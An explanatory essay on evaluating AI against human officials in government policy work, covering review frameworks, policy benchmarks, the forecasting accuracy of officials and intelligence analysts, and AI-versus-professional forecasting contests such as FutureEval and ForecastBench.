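Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with a two-stage review, at least for high-stakes uses. In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing. It first checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it is unacceptable however accurate the system is. Green gives police facial recognition as an example. If the use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task at hand and openness about the code, training data and development, with stricter standards when the stakes are higher.

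| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. The agency should assume that human oversight will fail unless the tests show otherwise.

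In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on the technology's proposed uses and impacts, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the council's approval.

Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction but not decisions that weigh predictions against other considerations. A health ministry could therefore use it to forecast admissions, but not to choose between a new hospital and a new road. AI could still provide a good deal of policy advice, since forecasts and summaries are most of what a minister reads before choosing.

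Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) make a more demanding proposal in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. They set three preconditions for using simulations in which LLMs play the members of a population and policymakers see how they respond to a policy. A government, they point out, could use the same simulation of immigrants to design better services or to find the most effective way to exclude them. They also argue that predictive accuracy can't validate such a simulation, because rejected policies have no outcomes to check its predictions against.

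- **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.** Past records reflect past discrimination, so a close match with them is not enough. Developers should also check the results against what the community reports, and disclose what the model can't capture.
- **Don't simulate people without their participation.** The people affected should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should have a formal chance to dispute how officials interpret the results.
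- **Don't simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the model. The party that commissions it should not control its validation, and people affected need a way to challenge its use.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation and how policymakers have used it, including the failures.

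The argument against predictive accuracy goes too far where a randomized trial has measured a policy's effect. It is much stronger for a national immigration law that no one can test on a random half of the country. Some of the preconditions also take longer to meet than others. Naming the people responsible and using an independent validator would improve almost any model, whereas designing every simulation with the people it represents could take months. A ministry that gives up a simulation for lack of time will probably rely on its officials' assumptions about how immigrants behave, which nobody will have validated with immigrants either.

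### How to test a fixed standard

For some duties, testers can count breaches. To check that an AI treats like cases alike, a ministry could give it 300 pairs of grant applications, identical except for an irrelevant detail such as the applicant's name, and count the pairs that get different recommendations. Even if it finds none, the true rate of breaches may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no breaches in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. With no breaches in 300 pairs, the ministry can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 pairs without a breach.

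Other tests use an answer key and report the share of questions the AI gets right.

Ready-made tests seldom fit government work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They used research on public administration to derive criteria for a useful benchmark. Its tasks should be realistic, depend on one another as the steps of real work do, and either come from the public sector or have the same requirements as public-sector work. It should also report cost and fairness alongside performance.

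Of the 518 papers that presented a benchmark for agents, 308 used realistic tasks. Only 94 of those also linked the tasks into a process, and eight of the 94 concerned public-sector work, such as court administration and climate finance. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Across all 518 papers, 20.7% reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness.

An LLM sorted the papers, and its labels sometimes differed from those the researchers gave a sample of 54 by hand. It counted more benchmarks as following a process (27% against 9%) but fewer as concerning the public sector (15% against 24%), so the figure of eight may be too low. The finding that no benchmark met every criterion is more reliable, because only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness for any kind of work. The criteria are also easier to meet than the duties of government, since a benchmark could satisfy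 them all without testing whether the AI's advice was lawful or its stated reasons were true.

#### RAND's truthfulness test

Policy advisers judge every day whether a report supports a claim. The research organisation RAND tested AI systems on this skill in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The systems had to sort claims about research reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separate, for example, partly inaccurate claims from claims that the report doesn't support. They chose the right category 48% to 54% of the time, while random guessing among six equally common categories would be right about 17% of the time.

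*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an article in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives more detail about the full report, but it needs some caution because ChatGPT wrote it. According to the article, RAND tested three set-ups on 240 claims from 14 reports. A system that retrieved relevant passages scored 48%, one that also used a map of how the reports' contents connect (GraphRAG) scored 54%, and one that took in long documents whole scored 53%. When the researchers reduced the six categories to two, accuracy rose to 75–80%.

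The article gives an example of what the two-way scoring can hide. One claim was that several measures of teachers' stress had all shown a statistically significant increase. GraphRAG rated it true, but an expert rated it partly true because the report didn't describe the rise in one measure, difficulty coping, as significant. A minister who relied on GraphRAG's answer would be broadly right but would overstate the evidence.

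RAND's summary doesn't name the LLMs inside these systems, and it recommends that researchers try newer reasoning models, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems a ministry could buy now. If the newsletter is right that RAND relied on individual experts' ratings and did not measure how often they agreed, it's also unclear how well a second expert would have scored.

#### PolicyBench and POLIS-Bench

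*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. Some ask for facts such as a policy's date. Others test whether the AI understands a policy's aims and the institutions involved, or can apply the policy to a situation. Most are multiple-choice or true/false, and LLMs grade the open-ended answers against reference answers. Of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 66.34%.

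The models generally did worst at recalling facts and best at applying policies. An overall score therefore penalises an AI for forgetting dates that an official would look up. It also can't show how the AI compares with officials, because the human participants were 12 university students without policy expertise. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real policy analysis involves more ambiguity and value-sensitive reasoning than the test formats can capture.

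*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has 3,058 questions based on Chinese and English policy texts. The AI has to find and interpret a clause, propose a solution to a problem, or judge whether something complies with the rules. Each answer is scored on how closely its wording resembles a reference answer, and an LLM separately judges whether it is correct. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest similarity of the 11 general-purpose models (0.71) but the lowest accuracy (0.40). Yang and colleagues call answers that look reasonable but depart from what the policy means "false success". DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy of the 11 (0.77). Judging compliance was the hardest task on average, which is a worrying result for lawfulness.

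They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,500 of the questions and tested it on the other 558. Its accuracy rose from about 0.53 to about 0.96, far above DeepSeek-R1's, while its score on a difficult science test stayed at 37%. The model had become very good at POLIS-Bench, but it's much less clear that it had become a better policy adviser. Each policy text supplied about three questions, and the researchers split the questions at random, which implies that about 97% of the test questions came from a text also used in training. PolicyBench avoids this problem in its own training experiment by keeping all the questions on a document on the same side of the split.

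A high score on either benchmark shows that an AI can give the expected answers about published policies, but not that it would notice a missing option, treat two similar regions alike or give advice that a minister could defend in court. Neither benchmark sets a pass mark, so both are incomplete even as fixed standards.

### Do officials meet the same standards?

Human officials often fail to give their real reasons or to treat like cases alike. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which 31 judges had an hour to decide an appeal against a conviction and explain their reasoning. Sympathy for the defendant seems to have influenced their decisions, but they avoided mentioning it. Some reversed the conviction although their written reasons pointed towards upholding it. The sample is small and judges normally have more than an hour, but giving reasons is part of their job. Other judges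 have treated Black and white defendants differently even when their risk scores were equal.

Defenders of fixed standards can accept all this and still argue that bribe-taking by some officials doesn't justify an AI that takes bribes. When an official gives false reasons, a court can overturn the decision and the agency can discipline the official, so the standard remains enforceable even when people break it. The equivalent for an AI would be a named person who is accountable for the system and has the authority to withdraw it. Appointing one would remove much of the difference between AI and officials. If a ministry can't do that, it has a stronger reason to reject the AI than the system's error rate.

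It's harder to say who should set the threshold, and at what level. Green wants democratic approval and stricter validation when the stakes are higher, but he gives no number, and a city council has no obvious way to decide whether 90% accuracy is enough. People can often check whether a duty has been met without a number, by asking whether the record names a responsible official or whether a cited law exists. But testing turns some of these duties into matters of degree, as in the example of the 300 pairs, and someone then has to decide how many breaches are too many. Experts can estimate the harm from each breach, but how much harm to accept is a political choice.

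When neither the AI nor the officials meet the standard, the right response depends on whether government has to act. Police can do without facial recognition, so they can stop using it if no one can do so lawfully and fairly. A treasury has to produce a budget even when every forecast falls short. Like the health ministry that needed warnings of bed shortages, it should use the best forecast available and say how poor it is.

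### Minimum requirements first, comparison second

These difficulties suggest combining the two views. A ministry would first apply a few minimum requirements, then compare the options that pass on accuracy, speed and cost. Suppose it has three options for preparing briefings on school funding.

| Option | Can readers trace each claim to a source? | Share of claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|
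| AI system A | No | 96% |
| AI system B, with officials checking | Yes | 93% |
| Officials alone | Yes | 88% |

If the ministry looked only at accuracy, it would choose system A, and a minister who faced a legal challenge might be unable to show what she had based her decision on. If it required both traceable sources and 95% accuracy, it would reject all three options and have no briefing. Under the combined view, it would require traceable sources from everyone, reject system A and choose system B.

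Both sides already accept something close to fixed standards. Green puts red lines and trustworthiness first, but then asks for proof that an algorithm improves on human decisions. Coglianese and Lai, the leading advocates of comparing algorithms with humans, also set preconditions before the comparison begins.

The main danger is that the list of minimum requirements keeps growing until no real option can meet them all. A requirement belongs on the list if a breach would make the decision illegitimate and the ministry is willing to impose it on its officials too. Lawfulness and a named person in charge easily qualify, but a high accuracy score usually doesn't, since poor forecasts alone don't make a budget illegitimate.

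Trustworthiness is the difficult case. An AI that invents its sources shouldn't be considered for comparison with officials, but a ministry that demanded near-perfect summaries might reject a system that misreads fewer documents than its own staff. Green would require an AI to be trustworthy before comparing it with officials, while a supporter of comparison would set a low minimum standard and otherwise judge the AI on its measured performance. How much that disagreement matters in practice depends on how accurate officials are.

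## How accurate are officials and policy experts?

Accuracy depends heavily on the task. Officials usually overestimate what policies will achieve, but some government analysts forecast world events very well. There is no record to judge officials by for a great deal of public spending.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Many US states offer families a small sum of money for opening a tax-free college savings account. Briscese and List tested such offers with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (2024). In a pilot, the office emailed 7,500 residents, split at random into four equal groups. One group got an ordinary marketing email, and the other three got the same email with an offer of $10, $50 or $100. Four of the 7,500 opened an account, as did 21 of the 150,000 people in the full trial.

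The researchers then described the pilot to staff from state treasurers' offices across the country and asked them to predict its results. Anyone whose guess was within 30% of the actual result had a chance to win a gift card. The 143 officials who replied expected, on average, that 5% of the people offered no money would open an account. That would have been about 94 people, but only one did. A sample of 1,200 members of the public did worse, predicting 8%.

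The officials also greatly overestimated the effect of the financial incentives. On average, those who hadn't seen the pilot's results predicted that the best of the three incentives would raise sign-ups in the full trial by 19.5 percentage points. All 21 new accounts belonged to people who had been offered money, but if the four groups were the same size, even the most successful offer raised sign-ups by only about 0.03 percentage points.

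This evidence covers only one policy, about one in eight of the invited officials took part, and not all of them worked on college savings. But nothing the researchers measured about the officials, including their experience, reliably predicted who would be too optimistic. Briscese and List also cite a German survey of 88 county heads, mayors and other local officials. According to its title, policymakers believe "money motivates more than it does".

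Experts outside government make similar mistakes. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* asked 280 people to predict the results of a trial in Pakistan, in which provincial politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents and sometimes asked them a question. Most of the forecasters were political scientists, but 27 were policy professionals at a Pakistani research institute. The calls had no effect on what constituents thought of their politicians or government, either in a pilot or at full scale. The forecasters expected effects often more than five times as large as the trial's estimates, and they remained too optimistic even after learning the pilot had found no effect.

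They were also poor at predicting how people would respond to the calls. On average they guessed that just over half would pick up the phone, and that just over half of those would answer the politician's question. The first guess was about 25 percentage points too low and the second about 25 points too high. Forecasters who knew little about this kind of programme lowered their second guess by 16 points if they had seen the pilot's results, but those who called themselves familiar with the research barely changed theirs.

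The familiar group may have assumed that nobody would expand a failed pilot without fixing it first, a possibility the paper considers. That assumption was reasonable but wrong in this case. A forecaster with no special knowledge would have done better to predict no effect, since about half of published randomized trials in economics find none.

The largest body of evidence comes from a website where researchers post studies so that other people can predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

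In the same data, the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Suppose officials expect three programmes to raise school attendance by 4, 8 and 12 percentage points, and the gains measured in trials are 2, 4 and 6. Every forecast is double the measured gain, but the ranking is right, so a minister who can afford only one programme would pick the one that raises attendance most. But if she weighed the forecasts against the programmes' costs, she might pay for all three when only one was worth the money.

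An agency that knew its forecasts were usually double the actual results could correct new forecasts by halving them. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to shrink forecasts like this and how to give more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate. An agency can do this only if it has kept its old forecasts and measured what happened.

### Competing with simple rules

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared experts' predictions with a model that always predicted an effect of zero, and found that the experts were no more accurate. It used data from 126 randomized trials by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which try to influence behaviour through small changes such as a reworded letter. The experts were 237 behavioural scientists from universities, non-profits, government agencies and nudge units, who each predicted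 the results of 14 of the trials. The LLMs that Vivalt tested on economics trials comfortably beat a prediction of zero effect.

Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran two forecasting tournaments for teams of social scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 86 teams in one and 120 in the other. The teams predicted monthly changes in American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In results published in 2023, the average team did no better than members of the public or simple statistical models, such as the past average or a straight-line trend. Teams with expertise in the subject did better, as did teams that used simple models and based their predictions on earlier data.

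Social trends are hard to predict during a pandemic, and social scientists mostly explain behaviour rather than forecast it. Even so, an agency that has never compared its experts' forecasts with a rule like "no change" can't assume that the experts would be more accurate.

### Learning from evidence

An adviser who starts out too optimistic can still be useful if she learns from new results. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied this with 378 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks. Participants estimated how likely a cash-transfer programme was to have various effects on school enrolment in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled.

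The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about such programmes. They weren't necessarily wrong, because their expectations were distributed much like the results of real studies of similar programmes. Within the range possible here, those studies found an average gain of 4.4 percentage points. If the policymakers made a mistake, it was that each was too sure of their own estimate.

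Vivalt and Coville then showed everyone invented results from two further studies, and compared how people changed their minds with how they should have done. The rule for an ideal learner is:

New estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study's result)

Variance measures uncertainty, so k, the weight given to the study, is larger when the study is more precise. If an official expects a gain of 3 points and an equally certain study finds 5, k is one half and she should raise her estimate to 4. If the study's variance is four times hers, k is one fifth and she should raise it only to 3.4. A study that finds a gain of 1 point should lower her estimate by as much as an equally precise study that finds 5 raises it.

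People departed from this rule by changing their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and by paying too little attention to how precise a study was. Vivalt and Coville estimate that these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal learner would, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers were not significantly more biased than researchers. Showing people each study's sample size, instead of the equivalent statistical range, brought them closer to the ideal.

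A 10% error is small next to the gap in the college-savings study, so biased learning can't be the main reason officials there were so far off. They also learned quickly when the evidence was clear. Briscese and List showed half of them the pilot's results, as four numbers on a screen, before they predicted the full trial. Those officials expected the best incentive to add about 1 percentage point, while the officials who hadn't seen the results expected 19.5. The lower estimate was still too high, but it was a far better basis for a decision.

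### Forecasting events

The best-known evidence against experts comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he tracked the forecasts of 284 political and economic experts for about two decades. According to *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article from the US think tank IFP, Tetlock found that regional specialists predicted the future of their own region little better than random guessing. They outperformed undergraduates, but the better statistical models easily beat even the best experts. The experts were also overconfident.

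Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. A government analyst has to defend each forecast to a manager, and may have to explain to a minister why it was wrong. The Canadian intelligence forecasts described earlier are therefore closer to an institutional baseline, and they were much more accurate. Mandel and Barnes found that 94% of the 1,514 forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the uncertainty of the questions, minus discrimination, plus calibration:

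0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Mandel and Barnes left out some forecasts, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. To check, they counted every vaguely worded forecast as 50%, which raised the Brier score only to 0.097. Including the forecasts with unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090.

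It is harder to rule out that the questions were easy. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, and one example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Such wars are rare, so anyone can score well on questions like that by giving low probabilities. The outcome variance of 0.240 implies that the outcomes split roughly 60–40, so an analyst couldn't have succeeded by giving the same answer every time. But some forecasts said that something would *not* happen, so many could have been easy even if the outcomes were evenly split. Tetlock's experts answered different questions, so the gap between 76% and 20% doesn't measure how much better the Canadians were.

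Where the analysts erred, it was mostly by being too cautious. Events that they called likely happened even more often than they said, and the caution was greater on difficult and important questions. This is easy to correct after the fact with a formula that pushes each forecast f away from 50%:

Corrected forecast = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, the value that worked best, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. Mandel and Barnes rounded the results to the steps on the analysts' own scale, so that 75% became 90%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. Still, an agency could try this at almost no cost before buying an AI.

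Later Canadian research supports the main finding. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013 that used words such as "likely" by converting the words into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that much of the accuracy is lost if readers interpret the words in their own way, so a minister may come away with a less accurate forecast than the analyst made.

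Little is known about whether other countries' analysts are as good. Mandel and Irwin report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, and Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, say the US intelligence community doesn't track its own systematically. They add that many scholars and officials think the community's poor reputation is based on a handful of cases.

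Reports that contain no numbers are difficult to score. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts read 41 US intelligence reports they hadn't written and estimate the probability each report implied for various events. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with a prediction market in which US intelligence analysts bet on the same questions, and concluded that the market was more accurate.

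Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report and updating | 0.150 |
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
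| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |

The last score, 0.252, is about what a coin-tosser would get, but it reflects the readers' skill and the vagueness of the prose as well as the judgement of whoever wrote the report. The readers had just written down their own opinions, and their interpretations of the reports tended to follow those opinions. Readers who forecast badly themselves also made the reports look inaccurate. The readers' own forecasts improved after they read the reports, so the reports may have been quite informative, although some of that improvement could have come from newer information.

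Mandel also lists ways in which forecasters in the market had an easier job than analysts who write reports. The forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, could update their forecasts, and found out how they had done. Analysts usually have to answer the questions their managers assign, by a deadline.

### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

People often repeat the claim that the best amateur forecasters, using Google and common sense, were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The claim comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began funding in the early 2010s, and it became public through an unsourced leak to the *Washington Post*.

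IFP traced the claim to an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues, which found a gap of about 35%. The amateurs' combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' prediction market. But the study combined the two groups' forecasts differently. It gave more weight to amateurs with good records and made other adjustments known to improve accuracy. The analysts' market gave more weight to whoever was most confident at the time, which is a much worse guide than a track record.

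The method of combining forecasts can greatly affect the accuracy of the result. Suppose two people predict an event that then happens. One, who has a good record, says 80%, and the other, who has a poor one, says 40%. A simple average is 60%, for a Brier score of 0.16. Giving the better forecaster three times the weight raises the combined forecast to 70% and improves the score by 44%, to 0.09, even though neither person's forecast has changed.

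When the comparison treated both groups' forecasts more alike, the amateurs' advantage fell to about 10% and was not statistically significant. The groups may have been equally accurate, but the study covered only 139 questions and could easily have missed a modest gap. One of the IFP article's two authors co-leads a forecasting group, so he had little reason to play down the amateurs' success.

The corrected figure also doesn't show how analysts compare with superforecasters. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver objects that the Goldstein study drew on thousands of tournament participants, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters. If so, the best amateurs may have had a larger advantage than 10%, but the study didn't measure it. This matters when choosing a comparator because AI companies like to compare their models with superforecasters, whom AI has probably matched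 on one leading test, according to a 2026 report that Vivalt cites. We could infer from such a match that AI beats intelligence analysts only if we knew that superforecasters beat them on the questions analysts answer.

Officials and experts have predicted some events better than amateurs and others worse. From early December 2021, US intelligence warned of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and later of a very high one. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. The agencies had secret sources, but gathering secret information is a large part of their job. Metaculus users did better on COVID-19, predicting US cases and deaths more accurately than a panel of experts.

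Combining subject expertise with forecasting experience seems to work best. IFP describes a project with 217 questions on infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. A health ministry might therefore gain more by training its epidemiologists to forecast than by replacing them with outside forecasters. However, the experts in this project had volunteered to make forecasts and may have been better at it than most experts.

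### Budgets, growth and the cost of regulation

Unlike most government bodies, finance ministries and budget offices publish numerical forecasts on a fixed schedule, and some later publish a review of their errors.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, has found its economic forecasts to be about as accurate as those of the White House and private forecasters. Its 2015 review of its revenue forecasts found that they had been a little too high on average, and more so six years ahead than two. The main reason was that the CBO could not predict when recessions would come. Other government agencies' forecasts were about as accurate. The CBO therefore does well when compared with its peers, although it and every other forecaster would fail a fixed standard such as giving warning of recessions.

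The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK's official forecasts since 2010, when the government took the job away from the Treasury to protect the forecasts from political pressure. Its most persistent error has been about productivity, or how much workers produce per hour. It repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover from the 2008 financial crisis, but growth stayed weak for most of that period. In November 2025 it cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Independence removes political pressure as a source of optimism, but an independent forecaster can still be slow to accept that past growth is no longer a good guide.

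Regulators often overestimate what their rules will cost, though critics sometimes accuse them of hiding the cost. In 2000, the economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American, and found that the predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for three.

For environmental and workplace-safety rules, the agencies were often right about unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, and when they were wrong they guessed too high about as often as too low. Total costs came out lower than predicted largely because the rules achieved less than expected, in part because some companies didn't comply, so the overestimates don't mean that the agencies were cautious. The agencies may also have overestimated the benefits, which would make this another case of officials expecting a policy to do more than it did.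 For rules that gave companies a financial incentive to cut pollution, however, the cost per tonne was consistently lower than predicted, partly because companies found cheaper methods. The study is old, and it could only cover rules whose costs someone had later checked.

### Policies that nobody evaluated

Much of what governments do has never been evaluated. In 2019 the UK Prime Minister's Implementation Unit reviewed major government projects with a total cost of £432 billion. It found robust plans to evaluate the impact of only 8% of that spending, and no plans to evaluate 64% of it. The government has since created an Evaluation Task Force to improve evaluation, so the current figures are probably better.

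When officials recommended those projects, they presumably predicted what the projects would achieve. Without an evaluation, no one can score those predictions or an AI's predictions about the same projects. The agency's institutional baseline is therefore unknown rather than low, and a company has no evidence for claiming that its system outperforms the agency's staff.

The policies that get evaluated may not be typical, either. Nudges, cash transfers and marketing emails are easy to test because an agency can give them to some people and not others, whereas a new tax system or a defence treaty usually applies to everyone at once. Officials may be better or worse at predicting the effects of policies that apply to everyone than the trials suggest.

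Disappointing results could also make officials less willing to collect more evidence. Briscese and List showed some of their officials that the savings incentives had failed in the pilot. These officials rated their interest in a meeting about further experiments at 60% on average, compared with 67% among those who hadn't seen the results. Only 4% clicked on links to learn more about randomized trials, compared with 11% of the others. The sample was so small that both differences could be due to chance, and the officials who saw the results gave more money to new trials when dividing up an imaginary budget. But they may have had reason to be wary, because members of the public who saw the results had less trust in the competence of the agency that ran the trial. An agency that measures its own accuracy can therefore look less competent than one that doesn't.

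## Does AI forecast events better than people?

Few agencies score their officials' forecasts, so public tests compare AI with other people, mainly professional forecasters and superforecasters. These forecasters were usually much more accurate than AI until mid-2025. In 2026 the best AI systems have roughly caught up, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

Two tests matter most because they keep adding questions about events that haven't happened yet. This avoids leakage, where an AI system has access to the answer through training data or search before it makes its forecast. In FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals and AI systems answer the same questions. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters who made their forecasts in 2024.

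### FutureEval

In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours to the bots, AI systems that forecast without human help, and closed it an hour and a half later. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Of the 297 questions that counted, Metaculus picked 99 largely at random and also gave them to ten professionals, whom it calls Pros. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

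Metaculus then formed two teams. One was all ten Pros. The other was the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros didn't answer, so no bot could join the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

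Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A score of zero is a tie, and a positive score means the bots won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question for every season in which the two teams competed.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
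|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A bot team would score about −20 if it always gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 corresponds to a shortfall of less than 1%. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so we can't tell exactly when the bots caught up.

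The summer result is consistent with equal skill, but a small real advantage for either side could also have produced it. Its p-value was 0.935, which means that two equally skilled teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so it included a modest lead for the Pros and a smaller one for the bots.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions but were only slightly ahead on average, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This can easily happen with a logarithmic score. If the Pros give an unlikely event a 5% chance and the bots give it 15%, the bots score 11 points less than the Pros when it doesn't happen and 110 points more when it does. One surprise can therefore make up for about ten small losses. For a ministry that cares most about surprises, the average score may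 be a better guide than the number of wins.

Individual Pros still have an edge over the bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard, down from nine in spring. The teams were closer than the individuals, probably partly because the Pros could read one another's forecasts. Each Pro's forecast already drew on the group's knowledge, so combining them added less.

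The bot team is also much better than a typical bot. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots would have scored −12.08. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51, so a ministry that bought a single system shouldn't expect it to be as accurate as the team.

It also shouldn't expect that accuracy from a general-purpose chatbot with a short prompt. Metaculus runs bots of roughly this kind, which search for news, use a prompt of about 30 lines and combine five forecasts. The best of them placed in the top ten in every earlier season that Metaculus lists, but fell to 18th of 173 in spring 2026 as other bot makers improved the software around their models. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that season, so a good bot needn't be expensive.

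FutureEval is a demanding test for AI because Metaculus chooses Pros for their accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros may also have had help from AI, since *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If so, FutureEval compares AI alone with experts who used AI, and experts without it might have done worse.

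### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup, and de Neufville counted five AI systems in the top ten. AI systems took the top two places when that Cup ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first time an AI had won. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

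Winning a contest with so many entrants and so few questions depends partly on luck. Although de Neufville works with Preseen and so has some interest in AI's success, he compares these results to exhibition matches.

How well one of Metaculus's own bots did in the spring Cup depends on which people it is compared with. Metaculus ranked it 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but most of them answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, which put it in the bottom half.

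### How ForecastBench compares different questions

The superforecasters and the AI systems on ForecastBench answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, explains that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, 21 July 2024. AI systems have entered many rounds since then, each with 500 new questions.

Half of these are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

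A plain Brier score would favour whoever had the easier questions, so ForecastBench subtracts a measure of difficulty:

Adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − difficulty of the question

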